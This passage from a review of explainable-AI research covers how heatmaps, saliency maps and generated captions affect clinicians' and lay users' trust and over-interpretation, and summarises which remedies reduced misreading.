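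Clinicians do not reliably report how maps affect them. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a study by Prinster and colleagues in which explanations that pointed to features of the case made radiologists more accurate and more receptive to the AI than explanations based on typical examples. The radiologists were largely unaware of this influence on their trust. In another study the paper cites, clinicians said they were sceptical of AI advice but relied on it anyway. The paper also reports that less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations, while experts did not benefit significantly.

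In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians about several explanation formats. The physicians rated a box around the relevant area combined with a written report as the most understandable, complete, quick and applicable. Half of the participants trusted false diagnoses, but that figure combines all the formats, so it doesn't show whether the preferred format was better at preventing misplaced trust.

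Maps can also make doctors distrust a model. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists judged maps from a model for diagnosing a muscle disease and complained that the highlights were too broad, fell on the wrong anatomy, favoured one side of the body and used confusing colour scales. Five ended up fully distrusting the model, and the other two leaned that way. They were comparing the size and position of the coloured areas with the anatomy they expected to see. As with the mismatches on chest X-rays, they can't tell from this comparison whether the fault lies in the map or in the model. Some of the breadth may also come from a coarse grid, which would be no reason to distrust the diagnosis.

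*A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) describes two small studies that compare explanation formats. In one, 16 clinicians, including spine surgeons and radiologists, were more accurate and confident with the traditional colours for class activation maps (the family that includes Grad-CAM) than with alternatives, perhaps because the traditional colours were familiar. In the other, 12 radiology residents found a classifier's decisions easier to understand from counterfactual images than from saliency maps. A counterfactual image is a scan altered so that the classifier would give a different answer.

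### Which remedies reduced over-interpretation

A caption may not be enough to stop people from reading too much into a heatmap. In Xuan and colleagues' experiment, the lowest-scoring group had a short note explaining what their chart showed, but still recognised at most 29% of the questions the chart couldn't answer. Every group had the note, so it may have helped a little. People did better when the chatbot told them why the chart couldn't support the specific conclusion they had in mind.

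Captions can also go beyond what a heatmap shows. *LLEXICORP* (Kůr, Bajger and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to describe the channels that mattered most to an image classifier's answer. For each channel, the language model received a heatmap and several images that activated the channel strongly. One channel usually responded to wooden sticks laid side by side. It was important in a photograph that the network classified as a cheeseburger, where its heatmap highlighted some French fries. According to the caption, fries often accompany cheeseburgers and so reinforced the network's confidence. But the channel may simply have responded to parallel sticks, whatever they were made of. The language model had to choose from a list of possible relations between the pattern and the class, which included frequent co-occurrence and "no relation". The caption gave a plausible explanation that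 the heatmap didn't establish.

In a survey, 21 volunteers agreed in 75% of their responses that the summaries helped them understand the prediction, but in only 61% that the descriptions identified the highlighted areas. The survey had no group without captions and didn't test whether anyone drew a false conclusion, so it is evidence only of satisfaction.

A short label claims less than a whole sentence. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) splits a saliency map into separate maps for named concepts, such as a hornbill's yellow beak. Fifty-eight people saw a highlighted concept and tried to pick the matching explanation out of five. They were right 72% of the time with ConEx, compared with 58% and 34% for two older concept-based methods and 20% for guessing. This shows that people could recognise the concepts, but the experiment didn't include ordinary saliency maps or measure what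 people thought the network relied on.

| Remedy | Effect on over-interpretation | What people thought of it |
|---|---|---|
| Bars instead of shaded words (Schuff and colleagues) | Removed the effect of word length, but few others | No data |
| Corrected shading (Schuff and colleagues) | Stopped ratings from drifting, but distorted the effect of word length in a new way | No data |
| Explaining a chart's limits (Xuan and colleagues) | Reduced it | Contribution charts seemed less detailed |
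| Explaining limits and supplying another chart (Xuan and colleagues) | Reduced it most | More useful than explaining limits alone |
| Adversarial training with smoothing (*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*) | No test | Higher sufficiency and trust |
| Generated captions (Kůr and colleagues) | No test | Mostly helpful |
| Box with a written report (Wagner and Schlippe) | No separate result | Best of the formats |

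Satisfaction and understanding can move in opposite directions. When the chatbot explained only the limits of a contribution chart, people became better at recognising what they couldn't learn from the chart, but rated it as less detailed than did the group who saw the same chart with no chatbot. A designer who relied on ratings would have dropped the explanation of limits, although it improved understanding.

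None of these experiments tested a heatmap that shows its own uncertainty, for example by greying out areas where the noisy copies in SmoothGrad disagree. The evidence on coarser maps is indirect, because Zhao and colleagues' comparison of masks, contours and full heatmaps measured how well people thought a map fitted an object. A coarser map might stop people from reading meaning into the exact edge of a patch, but it wouldn't stop them from inferring that the network relied on whatever is under it.

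Training looks more promising, because the Navigator's users kept their advantage after the chatbot was gone. Exposure alone is not enough, since word length still affected Schuff and colleagues' participants after they had rated 150 sentences without feedback. In a comparable lesson for heatmaps, readers might explain a bright patch in their own words, learn which part of their explanation the map can't support, and then see what happens to the score when the patch is covered.
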